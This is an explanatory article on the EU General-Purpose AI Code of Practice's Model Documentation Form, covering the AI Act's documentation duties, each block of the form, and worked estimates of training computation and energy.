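# The Model Documentation Form of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

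## The form and the legal duties it serves

The Model Documentation Form is a template that developers of general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, can use to record technical facts about a model, including its design, training data, computing power and intended uses. It is an appendix to the Transparency chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which was published on 10 July 2025. Crosses beside each entry show whether it may go to the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers), national authorities, or companies that build products on the model. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), a regulation in force since 1 August 2024, requires developers to keep documentation of this kind. The Act does not mention the form, and no developer has to use it.

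### Models, providers and downstream providers

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for systems. A model is a component that needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become an AI system, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions about the Act. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that has "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems by other companies. This definition, in point 63 of the European Commission's *Article 3* page, excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

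The definition contains no number, which makes it hard for a developer to check a model against it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide one. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps used to measure computation) and it can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset takes roughly that much computation. The test is only indicative. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech meets the test without being general-purpose, while an unusually versatile model below the threshold can still qualify. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively,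 but the Commission has committed to following them when it enforces the Act.

The *provider* of a model is the person, company or public body that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. The provider can be based anywhere. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, and the guidelines list many ways to do so, including through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service or the provider's own chatbot. Under the guidelines, a company that commissions a model from a contractor and markets it is the provider. A developer remains the provider when it uploads its model to another company's repository. If a developer has clearly excluded the EU from a model's distribution and another firm builds the model into a system for the EU market, that firm becomes the model's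 provider.

The Act defines a *downstream provider* as the provider of an AI system that integrates a model, whether its own or someone else's. Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* instead applies the term to providers of AI systems "who intend to integrate" the model, which is also the wording of the documentation duty. A company can therefore be entitled to information before it has built anything.

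### What Article 53 requires

Article 53(1) of the Act places four duties on providers of general-purpose models. The form serves the duties in points (a) and (b), which concern documentation. Point (c) requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Point (d) requires a public summary of the training content, and the AI Office has issued a separate template for it.

Point (a), as set out on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires the provider to draw up technical documentation of the model, keep it up to date, and supply it on request to the AI Office and the national competent authorities (the member states' bodies that supervise AI systems). The documentation must include the model's training and "testing process and the results of its evaluation". This requirement is in the article itself and applies to every provider that has no exemption, not only to the makers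 of the most capable models. However, the published form has no field for evaluation results.

Point (b) covers the information that a provider must give to downstream providers. This information must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act. It must also contain certain minimum elements. A provider could therefore supply every listed element and still fall short if a company building on the model could not work out its limitations from what it received. The provider may protect trade secrets and other confidential business information.

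Authorities receive documentation when they request it, whereas downstream providers should receive theirs without having to ask, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines. The Commission's *Recital 101* page explains that downstream providers are informed because they need to understand a model to integrate it into their products and to fulfil their own legal obligations.

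Two annexes to the Act set the minimum contents, Annex XI for the authorities' documentation and Annex XII for the downstream providers' information. Both open with the words "at least". In the legal text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex XI* also says the information should be "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", but the opening of *Annex XII* has no such qualification. Section 1 of Annex XI covers all models. Section 2 adds items for models with systemic risk, the Act's most capable class. A model is presumed to belong to this class once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP.

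Article 53(6) lets the Commission amend both annexes by delegated act as technology develops. A delegated act is secondary legislation that the Commission adopts itself, so the lists on which the form is based can change without a revision of the Act.

### The Code and what signing it proves

Article 53 states what providers must document but gives little guidance on how. The Code is meant to supply that guidance. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Code has three separately authored chapters. Transparency and Copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while Safety and Security is only for the few whose models carry systemic risk. Nuria Oliver chaired the work on the Transparency chapter, with Rishi Bommasani as vice-chair.

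The Code is voluntary, but it gained legal weight when the European Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, assessed it as adequate. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirms both assessments. *EU AI Act* (2025), an overview by the law firm Latham & Watkins, dates them to 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply.

Under Article 53(4), providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate that they comply until a European harmonised standard exists (a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request). A provider that meets a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity for whatever the standard covers, but the article provides no such presumption for signing or following a code. Oliver and Bommasani's chapter states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

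Signing the Code simplifies a provider's relationship with the regulator. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing, the Commission will concentrate on checking whether providers that adhere to the Code do what it describes. Signatories can still be fined, but Latham & Watkins note that the AI Office will take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount, so signing may reduce a fine. A signatory may withdraw at any time.

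Providers can also sign only some chapters, as xAI did when it signed just Safety and Security. For the duties in the chapters they leave out, they lose the Code's benefits and, like providers that never signed, must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The Commission expects them to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, and suggests a gap analysis comparing those measures with the Code's. It has also warned that non-signatories may face more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. The Code thus has some influence even on companies that reject it, but Latham & Watkins argue that it would no longer be voluntary in any real sense if the AI Office held non-signatories to its specific requirements.

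### What signatories must do with the form

The Transparency chapter contains one commitment, on documentation, with three measures under it. Measure 1.1 commits signatories to documenting at least all the information the form refers to by the time they place a model on the market. The Code's term for this information is *Model Documentation*. Signatories "may choose to complete" the form to meet the commitment.

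Signatories must therefore record all the information listed on the form, but they do not have to use the form itself. A company that keeps the same information in its own database or internal documents satisfies Measure 1.1, provided that nothing is missing. Latham & Watkins write that providers "must complete" the form. This is wrong because signatories may record the information in another way, and providers outside the Code have made no commitment to it. A non-signatory may also fill in the form, but it would then have to defend the result to the Commission as its own adequate means of compliance.

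Under Measure 1.1, signatories will also update the Model Documentation when relevant facts change, including when they release new versions of the same model. They will keep earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after the model is placed on the market, so an authority that investigates the model several years later should be able to see what its provider had on record at the time.

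The chapter covers Section 1 of Annex XI and all of Annex XII. Section 2 of Annex XI lists additional items for models with systemic risk, and for these the chapter refers providers to Measure 10.1 of the Safety and Security chapter. Providers of such models therefore cannot meet all of their documentation duties with the form alone.

### Open-source models

Article 53(2) exempts providers from both documentation duties for some models released under a free and open-source licence. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the model's parameters, including its weights (the numbers it learns in training), along with information on its architecture and usage. Models with systemic risk are never exempt. The Transparency chapter's measures contain the same exemption, so a signatory does not have to draw up Model Documentation for an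 exempt model.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence that lacks any one of the four rights is not free and open-source for the purposes of the Act. The provider may not charge for the model, but it may require attribution and require anyone who redistributes the model to use the same or comparable terms. It may also verify users' identity for safety reasons, as long as the checks do not discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin.

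The exemption is based on the idea that publishing a model already achieves most of what documentation would. According to the guidelines, this is less true of training data, because a company can release a model's weights without revealing much about what it trained the model on. Exempt providers must therefore still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

### Modified models

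Many companies fine-tune an existing model, meaning they train it further on their own data, but few become providers of a general-purpose model by doing so. The guidelines set an indicative threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original model. If the original took 9 × 10^23 FLOP, a company that modifies it becomes the provider of a new model once its own training exceeds 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

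Often the company will not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. The Commission then sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it is not. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes it as primarily forward-looking.

A modifier that counts as a provider has to document only its modification, including any new training data, rather than the whole model. The Transparency chapter limits its commitments for modifiers in the same way. The limit keeps the duty proportionate, and it is also practical because a company that fine-tunes someone else's model may have no access to information about the original training.

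### When the duties apply

The documentation duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to providers that place new models on the market. For the first year, the European Commission had no power to fine them. The AI Office also promised to work with signatories that did not implement every commitment at once and to assume they were acting in good faith, according to the Commission's questions and answers on the Code.

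That period ended on 2 August 2026, when enforcement powers took effect. The Commission can now demand documentation, obtain access to models, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

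Under Article 111(3) (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. As of December 2026, a model from 2024 may therefore still be used lawfully in the EU without any of this documentation.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, shortly before enforcement of the Act began. Its main purpose was to postpone the deadlines for high-risk AI systems, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains, and it did not move the dates for general-purpose models. It also left Article 53 unchanged. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July marks the passages that the Omnibus added or amended, and Article 53 has no such marks. The article still refers to Annexes XI and XII for the documentation's minimum contents.

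## The fields and the kinds of answer they accept

The form has eight blocks, beginning with the model's identity and ending with its energy consumption. Providers can download the form from the European Commission as a Word file and fill it in. Above the first block, they enter the date of the last update and a version number, which help distinguish the current document from the earlier versions that signatories must keep.

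| Block | Labelled fields | What the provider records |
|---|---|---|
| General information | 6 | The provider, the model's name, evidence of its origin, release dates, any model it is based on |
| Model properties | 5 | Architecture, design, types of input and output, number of parameters |
| Methods of distribution and licences | 2 | Ways of obtaining the model, licence terms, other assets released with it |
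| Use | 6 | Usage policy, intended uses, suitable systems, requirements for integration |
| Training process | 2 | Stages of training, reasons for the main choices |
| Data used for training, testing and validation | 8 | Type, origin, amount and processing of the data, measures against unsuitable sources and bias |
| Computational resources | 3 | Training time, amount of computation, method of measurement |
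| Energy consumption | 4 | Energy used in training, computation needed to run the model, methods of measurement |

Some of these 36 labels cover more than one entry. "License", for example, covers a link to the licence, a description of its type, and a list of anything else released with the model. Other labels have two versions of the same entry, because some recipients get more detail than others.

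### Kinds of answer

Every provider that uses the form works with the same labels, so a reader knows where to look. Developers have more freedom with model cards, the short documents in which they describe their models to the public. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found 947 different section names in the cards it analysed, including 97 for usage information alone, which made systematic comparison nearly impossible. How much a reader can compare using the form depends on the kind of answer each field accepts.

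Providers tick boxes for the kinds of input and output a model handles (text, images, audio, video or others) and for the sources of its data. An authority with a hundred completed forms could quickly count how many models accept video. But a tick doesn't show amounts, so a provider that got nearly all its data from web crawling would tick the same box as one that got a small fraction that way.

For the number of parameters, there are eight fixed ranges:

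- 1–500 million
- 500 million–5 billion
- 5–15 billion
- 15–50 billion
- 50–100 billion
- 100–500 billion
- 500 billion–1 trillion
- over 1 trillion

A range indicates a model's scale without revealing its exact size. The ranges are coarse, particularly at the top. Models with 110 billion and 490 billion parameters fall into the same range, and the last range has no upper limit. Models of similar size, such as 49 billion and 51 billion parameters, can still fall into different ranges. Neighbouring ranges share an endpoint, so a model with exactly 5 billion parameters fits two. Few providers should need the lowest range, since the Commission associates its computation threshold for general-purpose models with about a billion parameters.

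Where providers enter an exact number, the form usually sets a minimum precision. They give the total number of parameters to at least two significant figures, such as 7.3 × 10^10 for a model with between 72.5 and 73.5 billion parameters. They give the energy used in training in megawatt-hours, also to at least two significant figures. The figures for computation and energy may be estimates, so providers explain in separate fields how they arrived at them.

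In the general information block, the provider gives two dates: the day it first released the model through any channel and the day it placed the model on the EU market. The second date shows whether the provider can still use the transition period for models on the market before August 2025. Neither date shows whether the release was a preview for a few customers or a general launch.

Links lead the reader to the full text of a licence or policy, which is more useful than a summary, but the provider can later change the linked page. The Code's rule on keeping old versions of the documentation does not mention linked pages, so an authority might find an acceptable use policy that did not apply when the provider completed the form. Providers can avoid this for the acceptable use policy by attaching a copy.

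Most of the remaining answers are free text. Fifteen fields have a recommended length, from 20 words for the model's architecture to 400 for the design of the training process. Together, the recommendations add up to 3,020 words, or about six pages. Only one, for the types of AI system that can use the model, is phrased as an upper limit ("up to 300 words"). For the others, the form does not specify whether the number is a minimum, a target or a maximum.

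### General information

The first block begins with the provider's legal name. Under "Model name", the provider enters a unique identifier, such as Llama 3.1-405B, including the name of the model's family if it has one. The provider also uses this field to list the publicly available versions that the document covers.

One document can therefore describe several versions of a model. This is consistent with the Commission's guidelines, which, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, treat everything the provider does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Combining versions can also make answers ambiguous. If only the latest version accepts audio, for example, the provider has one audio box for all versions and must explain the difference elsewhere.

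The "Model authenticity" field is for evidence of where the model came from. One example on the form is a secure hash, a short string that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. A company that downloads a model can compute the hash of its copy and compare it with the provider's. The form's other example is a URL endpoint, the web address at which a hosted model receives requests. The URL is weaker evidence because it identifies only the service, and the provider can replace the model behind it without changing the address.

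Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had difficulty scoring this field in *MÖVE*, a benchmark of language models for German public authorities. They turned parts of the form into 20 questions and used them to score 39 models on what their developers had made public. A strict reading that required published hashes would have penalised whole ways of distributing models, however carefully the developer had documented the model. They therefore gave full marks wherever the context made a model's origin clear, and accepted that nearly every model would score close to the maximum.

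Under "Model dependencies", a provider that has modified or fine-tuned an existing general-purpose model gives the name of that model and, if it has several versions, the version used. All other providers write "N/A". In March 2025, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) proposed that providers list all general-purpose models that the new model "builds upon" and, for each one, include its documentation, link to it, or state that it was not accessible. The final version does not require this documentation, so readers have to find it themselves.

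The final wording also covers only models "previously placed on the market", so a company that fine-tunes a research model it never released can apparently write "N/A". A model trained from scratch on another model's output may not count as a modification of that model either. If it does not, the provider would describe the other model in the data block, under the entry for the models and methods used to generate synthetic data.

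### Model properties

The form recommends 20 words for "Model architecture", which is enough for little more than a category, and gives the example "a transformer architecture". Most current language models use this neural network design, so the answer distinguishes very few of them. In the MÖVE scores, models received on average 97 percent of the available points for architecture, design objectives and size. The third draft had an additional entry for models with systemic risk, in which providers would have described the architecture in detail and pointed out departures from standard architectures, but the published form does not include it.

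In the "Design specifications of the model" field, providers describe the design and give their reasons and assumptions, with a recommended length of 100 words. The published field also contains the prompt "If any other please specify", which makes no sense there and looks like a leftover from the neighbouring tick-boxes.

For each type of input and output they tick, providers also enter a maximum size, or "N/A" if they have not defined one. The form does not specify a unit, so one provider could give its text limit in tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and another in characters or pages. Readers may need to convert these entries before comparing them.

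"Total model size" is the total number of parameters, given as an exact figure to one recipient and as a range to the others. The total is a good measure of the storage a model needs but a poorer measure of the computation needed to run it, because models with a *mixture-of-experts* design use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for each token. Two models with the same total can therefore need very different amounts of computation. Dalerci and colleagues used both the total and the active number of parameters to estimate energy consumption. The form has no field for active parameters, although the energy block contains a benchmark of the computation needed to run the model, which should reflect part of the difference.

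### Distribution and licences

Under "Distribution channels", providers list the ways they make the model available in the EU. These might include a subscription, an API (an interface through which other software sends requests to the model), firmware built into a device, or an open-source repository. The third draft covered every channel known to the provider, not only those in the EU.

For each channel, the provider also describes the level of access. The form gives two examples, weights-level and black-box access, without defining them. Weights-level access means that users can obtain the model's weights, run the model on their own machines and modify it. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and receive outputs. The form has no fixed scale, so providers may use different words for arrangements in between, such as an API that lets customers fine-tune a model but not download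 it.

Dalerci and colleagues had to be lenient with this field too. They counted a public repository on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, as sufficient documentation of access even if the developer had not used the words "weights-level access".

In the licence entries, the provider first links to the licence or states that none exists. In another entry, the provider describes the type of licence in free text. The suggested categories are free and open-source, less permissive (for instance, with restrictions meant to ensure ethical use), and proprietary. If there is no licence, the provider describes the terms on which others can use the model, such as its terms of service.

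Providers also list additional assets they make available, with instructions for obtaining each one and any licence that applies. These assets can include training data and the code for data processing, training, inference (running the trained model) and evaluation. This entry can show whether outsiders have what they need to repeat part of the developer's work. It covers only what the provider has released, so a company that keeps its evaluation code private does not have to mention it here.

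### Use

The "Use" block deals most directly with what other companies can do with the model. It starts with a link to the acceptable use policy, a copy of it, or a statement that there is none.

Under "Intended uses", providers can describe either the uses they intend or the uses they restrict or prohibit, in a recommended 200 words. If a provider lists translation and customer support as intended uses, a company that wants to summarise medical records cannot tell whether that would be acceptable. If the provider lists prohibited uses instead, the company can check whether summarising medical records is among them, but it does not learn which tasks the provider had in mind. Two complete forms are therefore hard to compare when one lists intended uses and the other lists prohibited uses.

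A provider that lists prohibited uses can leave out those already banned by EU or international law, including the practices that Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits. The answer should match the provider's instructions, terms and conditions, advertising and technical documentation. The field therefore requires little new analysis, but an authority could use it to check whether the provider describes the model consistently.

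Providers have the same choice in the next field, where they describe the types of AI system that others can, or should not, integrate the model into. The suggested examples include conversational assistants, decision support, cybersecurity and surveillance. Some are kinds of product and others are areas of application, so the list would not work well as tick-boxes.

Dalerci and colleagues found no public description of suitable AI systems for 38 of their 39 models, the worst result for any of their questions. They attribute this to developers marketing such models as general-purpose tools rather than as components for particular kinds of system. A developer may still have an answer in its private documentation, which their method could not detect. But the result suggests that many providers would have to write this entry from scratch.

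The block ends with three practical entries of about 100 words each. In the first, the provider describes what is needed to integrate the model into a system, such as instructions, infrastructure or tools. In the other two, the provider lists the hardware and software required to use the model, including versions. A provider that offers its model only through an API can write "N/A" for hardware, since the model runs on the provider's machines.

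### Training process

Both fields in this block are free text. In "Design specifications of the training process", providers describe the main stages and techniques, the key design choices and assumptions, and what they designed the model to optimise for. They also explain "the relevance of different parameters, as applicable". The form does not define "parameters" here. The word could mean the weights a model learns or settings its developers choose, such as the learning rate, which determines how strongly each training step changes the weights.

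The third draft had a separate field for the relevance of parameters and recommended 200 words for the description of training. Oliver and Bommasani merged the two fields in the final version and raised the recommendation to 400 words.

The form's sample answer for this field describes training a model from random weights in two stages. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a large collection of text, passing over the data once. They then make ten passes over a dataset of human preferences to make the model's responses more useful. The sample also names the algorithm that adjusts the weights (Adam) and the measure of error minimised in the first stage (cross-entropy loss).

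This summary is clear, but it has fewer than 80 words and would fit many chatbots. It explains the purpose of the second stage but not why the developers made ten passes over the preference data instead of two. Providers can explain such choices in the other field, "Decision rationale", which covers how and why they made their key choices and has a recommended length of 200 words. These reasons could be among the most informative answers on the form, because outsiders usually cannot work them out from the finished model. However, a provider could also fill the space with general statements about balancing quality and cost.

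### The quality of written answers

Under Measure 1.3 of the Transparency chapter, signatories make sure that their documentation is "controlled for quality and integrity". The measure does not define quality or name any of "the established protocols and technical standards" it encourages signatories to follow. At least one potentially relevant standard was still at an early stage when the Code came out. Two months later, NIST, the US standards agency, published its *Extended Outline* (2025), a plan for a standard on documenting datasets and models, with a clause set aside for templates.

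Similar problems affect the registers in which public bodies describe the algorithms they use. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) criticises a template by Eurocities, a network of European cities, for consisting entirely of free text without structured sub-fields. The Model Documentation Form is better because it has tick-boxes, ranges and numbers, but its training process block is just as unstructured. Separate entries for the number of stages, and for the objective and amount of data of each stage, would have made training methods easier to compare, though they might have suited unconventional methods less well.

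Without a shared standard, readers can disagree about whether an answer is adequate. In the MÖVE study, two team members scored the documentation as 0 (no information), 1 (partial) or 2 (clear and verifiable). An automated scorer built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different score in 27.4 percent of cases, which a team member then reviewed. This figure measures the ambiguity of free text only indirectly, because it also covers simpler questions, such as release dates, and the software may have made mistakes. Still, two officials reading the same 200-word rationale may reach different verdicts.

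### Where providers can leave a field empty

"N/A" is sometimes an informative answer. Under "Model dependencies" it means the model is not a modification of another model on the market, and under "Required hardware" it usually means customers do not run the model themselves.

It is less helpful under "Intended uses", where providers can write it if listing intended or prohibited uses would be "incompatible with the nature of the license". This presumably refers to licences that allow any use. Providers of open-source models with systemic risk, which have no exemption, could therefore leave out the intended uses of some of the most capable models, even if they have particular uses in mind.

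Providers must give evidence of authenticity and links to information about access only "where available". If the authenticity field is blank, the reader cannot tell whether the provider has no evidence or did not look for any. The entries on measures against unsuitable data and bias cover methods "if any", so a provider that took no such measures has nothing to describe.

The form rarely requires providers to explain a missing answer, but the energy used in training is one exception. If a provider cannot estimate this energy use because a hardware or computing company has not supplied critical information, it can write "N/A" but should disclose what type of information it lacks.

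Signatories must record the number of parameters and the amount of data and computation used in training, even if they keep these figures from the public. Among the proprietary models that Dalerci and colleagues examined, only OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had no published parameter count. OpenAI has signed the Code, so it must document the parameter count of any new general-purpose model it places on the EU market.

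## Entries on data, computation and energy

The form's last three blocks cover the data behind a model, the computation needed to train it, and the energy needed to train and run it. Providers answer most of the data questions in words and most of the computation and energy questions in numbers. The numbers depend heavily on what each provider counts and how, which limits how well they can be compared.

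### Sources of data

Providers tick the types of data they used (text, images, audio, video or others) and then the sources. The form leaves the definitions of the sources to the template for the public training summary, which is in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. That document is dated 24 July 2025, two weeks after the Code.

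| Box on the form | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Publicly available datasets | Collections that a third party compiled and that anyone can download free of charge |
| Private datasets from third parties | Data licensed from rightsholders, and other non-public data, for instance from data intermediaries |
| Web crawling | Content that the provider, or someone acting for it, collected from websites |
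| User data | Data from people's use of the provider's products, including conversations with its models |
| Synthetic data | Non-public output of an AI model that the provider generated, or had generated, for training |
| Other means | Anything else, such as offline material the provider digitised or data it paid people to label |

Some of the form's data categories exclude data that a reader might expect them to include. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, counts as a publicly available dataset, so a provider that trained only on it would leave "Web crawling" blank. User data includes conversations with a chatbot but excludes customer data that a provider uses to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose. Synthetic data includes text that an AI model wrote for training, but not text that a model only cleaned or labelled.

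The template's definitions also cover only training data, whereas this block of the form includes testing and validation data (used to check a model during and after training). It is therefore unclear whether a provider that bought a private set of test questions, but no private training data, should tick the box for private datasets.

### Selection, size and curation

Providers next describe, in a recommended 300 words, how they obtained and selected their data, how they annotated it, and which models and methods they used to generate synthetic data. For data from third parties, they also explain how they obtained the rights, unless the public summary already does so. The summary often won't, because it only has to state whether providers have commercial licences and which types of data these cover.

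Providers enter the amount of training, testing and validation data, with the unit. For example, a provider that trained a language model on 15 trillion tokens would enter 1.5 × 10^13 tokens for the training data. In the public summary, it would only tick "More than 10 trillion tokens".

What to count is not always obvious. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) mention a model trained 164 times on the same 61 billion tokens, for a total of about 10 trillion. The form calls for the size of the data, which suggests the smaller number, but the amount of computation depends on the larger one. The count also depends on when the developer makes it. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a technical report on a family of open Swiss language models, describes a pool of image data for fine-tuning that held 157.8 billion tokens at first. After the developers split and packed it for training, 143.4 billion remained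 for the smaller model, and either number could go on the form.

Two more written answers cover the data's scope (its subjects, regions and languages, in about 200 words) and its curation (in about 300 words). Curation includes removing advertisements, splitting text into tokens, and *back-translation*, a way to create extra training examples. The *Apertus 1.5* developers used back-translation to improve translation from German into Romansh, a small Swiss national language with six varieties. They machine-translated Romansh texts into German, then trained the model to turn the German back into the original Romansh. With 5,000 examples per variety, human raters scored the smaller model's translations into one variety at 77.1 percent, up from 51.8 percent for its predecessor. A provider summarising trillions of tokens in 300 words could easily leave out such a small dataset.

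### Unsuitable data and bias

Under "Measures to detect unsuitability of data sources", providers describe any methods they used to find data that is unsuitable given the model's intended uses. Examples are illegal content, child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, and personal data whose use would be unlawful. The recommended length is 400 words, one of the longest on the form. Providers do not have to report how much unsuitable material they found or removed, or how often their filters fail.

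The public summary has a similar section on removing illegal content, with blacklists, keywords and classifiers as examples of methods. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the developers of the first Apertus models filtered out personal information and toxic text before training, partly because anyone can retrain a model with public weights and undo safeguards added later. For such models, this field may be more informative than a description of the finished model's refusals.

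The bias field has a recommended length of 200 words and an inconsistent description. Its label refers to measures to "detect" biases, but the instructions are to describe methods "to address" them. It is therefore unclear whether a provider that measured a bias but chose not to correct it has anything to report. The form also doesn't define bias, which could mean unfair treatment of social groups or any skew in the data. *Apertus 1.5* reports that in one image dataset, 97.6 percent of the answers to yes/no questions were "yes", which can teach a model to say yes regardless of the image. This is an identifiable bias, but the drafters may not have intended the field to cover it.

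### The Open Data Institute's criticism

The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit that promotes trustworthy use of data, gave three rounds of feedback on the Transparency chapter. It welcomed the details the final version added on selection, annotation and synthetic data, but argues that the data entries still leave out too much.

The ODI objects to the form's open text boxes because they allow providers to write very little. It would prefer specific criteria and predefined categories, partly to prevent "transparency washing", where a company appears open without becoming more accountable. It also wants providers to identify their datasets with permanent identifiers, name the organisations that curated and annotated them, and describe the human labour involved. It says the documentation should be public, and should be machine-readable so that the AI Office and others can analyse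 many forms at once.

The criticism of the text boxes is convincing. "We removed duplicates and low-quality pages" would be a relevant answer under data curation, but nothing on the form indicates that the answer is too short. A list of standard steps, with a line for each, would show what is missing.

In its notice on the public summary, which predates the criticism, the Commission gives a reason to limit detail: companies need to protect trade secrets, including the exact mix of their data and how they curate it. This is a reasonable objection to publishing the whole form, but a less convincing one to asking more detailed questions, since everyone who receives the form must keep it confidential. The burden on small developers is a better reason to keep the form short, and the ODI itself proposes separate guidance for them.

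### Computation used in training

Providers report training time in wall-clock days, which measure how long training lasted, and in hardware days, which measure chip use. One hardware day is one chip working for one day. Providers list hardware days separately for each type of chip and explain what period they measured. They also report the total computation in FLOP, to at least two significant figures, and describe how they measured or estimated it. National authorities receive less precise versions of these figures.

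The hypothetical model is *dense*, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token. Training such a model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token: two to process the token, and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. The total is therefore

6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision often used in training. If the chips achieve 40 percent of that rate, training takes about 1.9 × 10^5 H100-days, or 46 days on 4,096 chips. The form requires at least one significant figure for both durations, so the provider could enter 5 × 10^1 wall-clock days and 2 × 10^5 H100-days.

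*Utilisation*, the share of a chip's maximum speed that training achieves, varies widely. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56 percent on H100s. Training of the larger *Apertus 1.5* model reached between 20 and 33 percent on related Nvidia chips. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent when training ran steadily and 18 percent including the slow periods after restarts. Training can still be fast at low utilisation. Beam's developers used newer chips with more than twice the H100's maximum speed, so each chip at 21 percent did more work per second than an H100 at 40 percent.

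An official can use the relationship between these figures to check a completed form. The form's sample entries are 4 × 10^5 days on A100s (an older Nvidia chip), 2 × 10^5 days on H100s, and 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The drafters probably didn't intend them to describe a single model. If a provider submitted them together, they would imply a utilisation of about 87 percent, far above the reported values, and the official would have good reason to ask for an explanation.

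### What the Commission's guidelines add

An annex to the European Commission's guidelines explains how to estimate training computation. Providers can use any method that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure, and the Commission expects them to document their assumptions. With that margin, the true figure for the hypothetical model could be between 4.5 × 10^24 and 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk.

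The annex describes two approaches. In the architecture-based approach, a provider calculates the number of operations from the model's design. For dense models, the annex gives the example of six operations per parameter per token. The first large Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its developers estimate that training took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, only about 7 percent more than the rule gives.

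The rule overstates the computation for mixture-of-experts models unless one counts only active parameters, as Beam's developers did. The form does not record the number of active parameters, so a recipient cannot use the rule to check the computation of such a model.

In the hardware-based approach, the provider multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their maximum speed and their utilisation. The result is only as accurate as the utilisation figure. In one example, the Commission assumes 50 percent for a model that took 370,000 H100-hours to train and arrives at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 20 percent, the result would be 2.6 × 10^23, a difference much larger than the permitted margin. Providers should therefore measure utilisation. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an observed average of about 21 percent for its language model and calculates a total of 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. It concludes that the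 model is a general-purpose model under the Act, although the total is below the Commission's indicative threshold of 10^23.

The guidelines also define training computation. For models without systemic risk, it is the computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters, while for models with systemic risk it is a cumulative total that also includes generating non-public synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. Developers do not have to include evaluations, exploratory research or the training of separate reward models. Figures just below and just above the systemic-risk threshold may therefore cover different kinds of computation.

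The Commission wrote these rules for applying the Act's thresholds, and the form's computation fields do not refer to them. A provider that has already estimated its training computation for the thresholds will probably reuse that estimate, but could define training computation differently on the form if it explains its method.

### Energy used in training

Providers can measure the energy used for training, in megawatt-hours (MWh), or estimate it from the computing resources used. At 700 watts, the maximum draw of an H100, the hypothetical model's 1.9 × 10^5 H100-days come to about 3,200 MWh.

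This figure covers only the chips. Processors, networks and cooling also need electricity. Data centres express their overheads as *power usage effectiveness*, the total electricity they consume divided by the amount that reaches the computers. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor*, a study of an Arabic language model, cites a value of 1.35 for one of the supercomputers its developers used. The developers of Apertus, in contrast, assumed that each of their chip modules drew 560 watts on average, below its limit of 660 watts. Applying these assumptions to the hypothetical model changes the result considerably:

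| Assumptions | Training energy |
|---|---|
| 40% utilisation, 700 W per chip, no overheads | 3,200 MWh |
| 56% utilisation instead of 40% | 2,300 MWh |
| 20% utilisation instead of 40% | 6,300 MWh |
| 560 W per chip instead of 700 W | 2,500 MWh |
| Data-centre overheads of 35% added | 4,300 MWh |
| Lowest combination: 56% utilisation, 560 W, no overheads | 1,800 MWh |
| Highest combination: 20% utilisation, 700 W, 35% overheads | 8,500 MWh |

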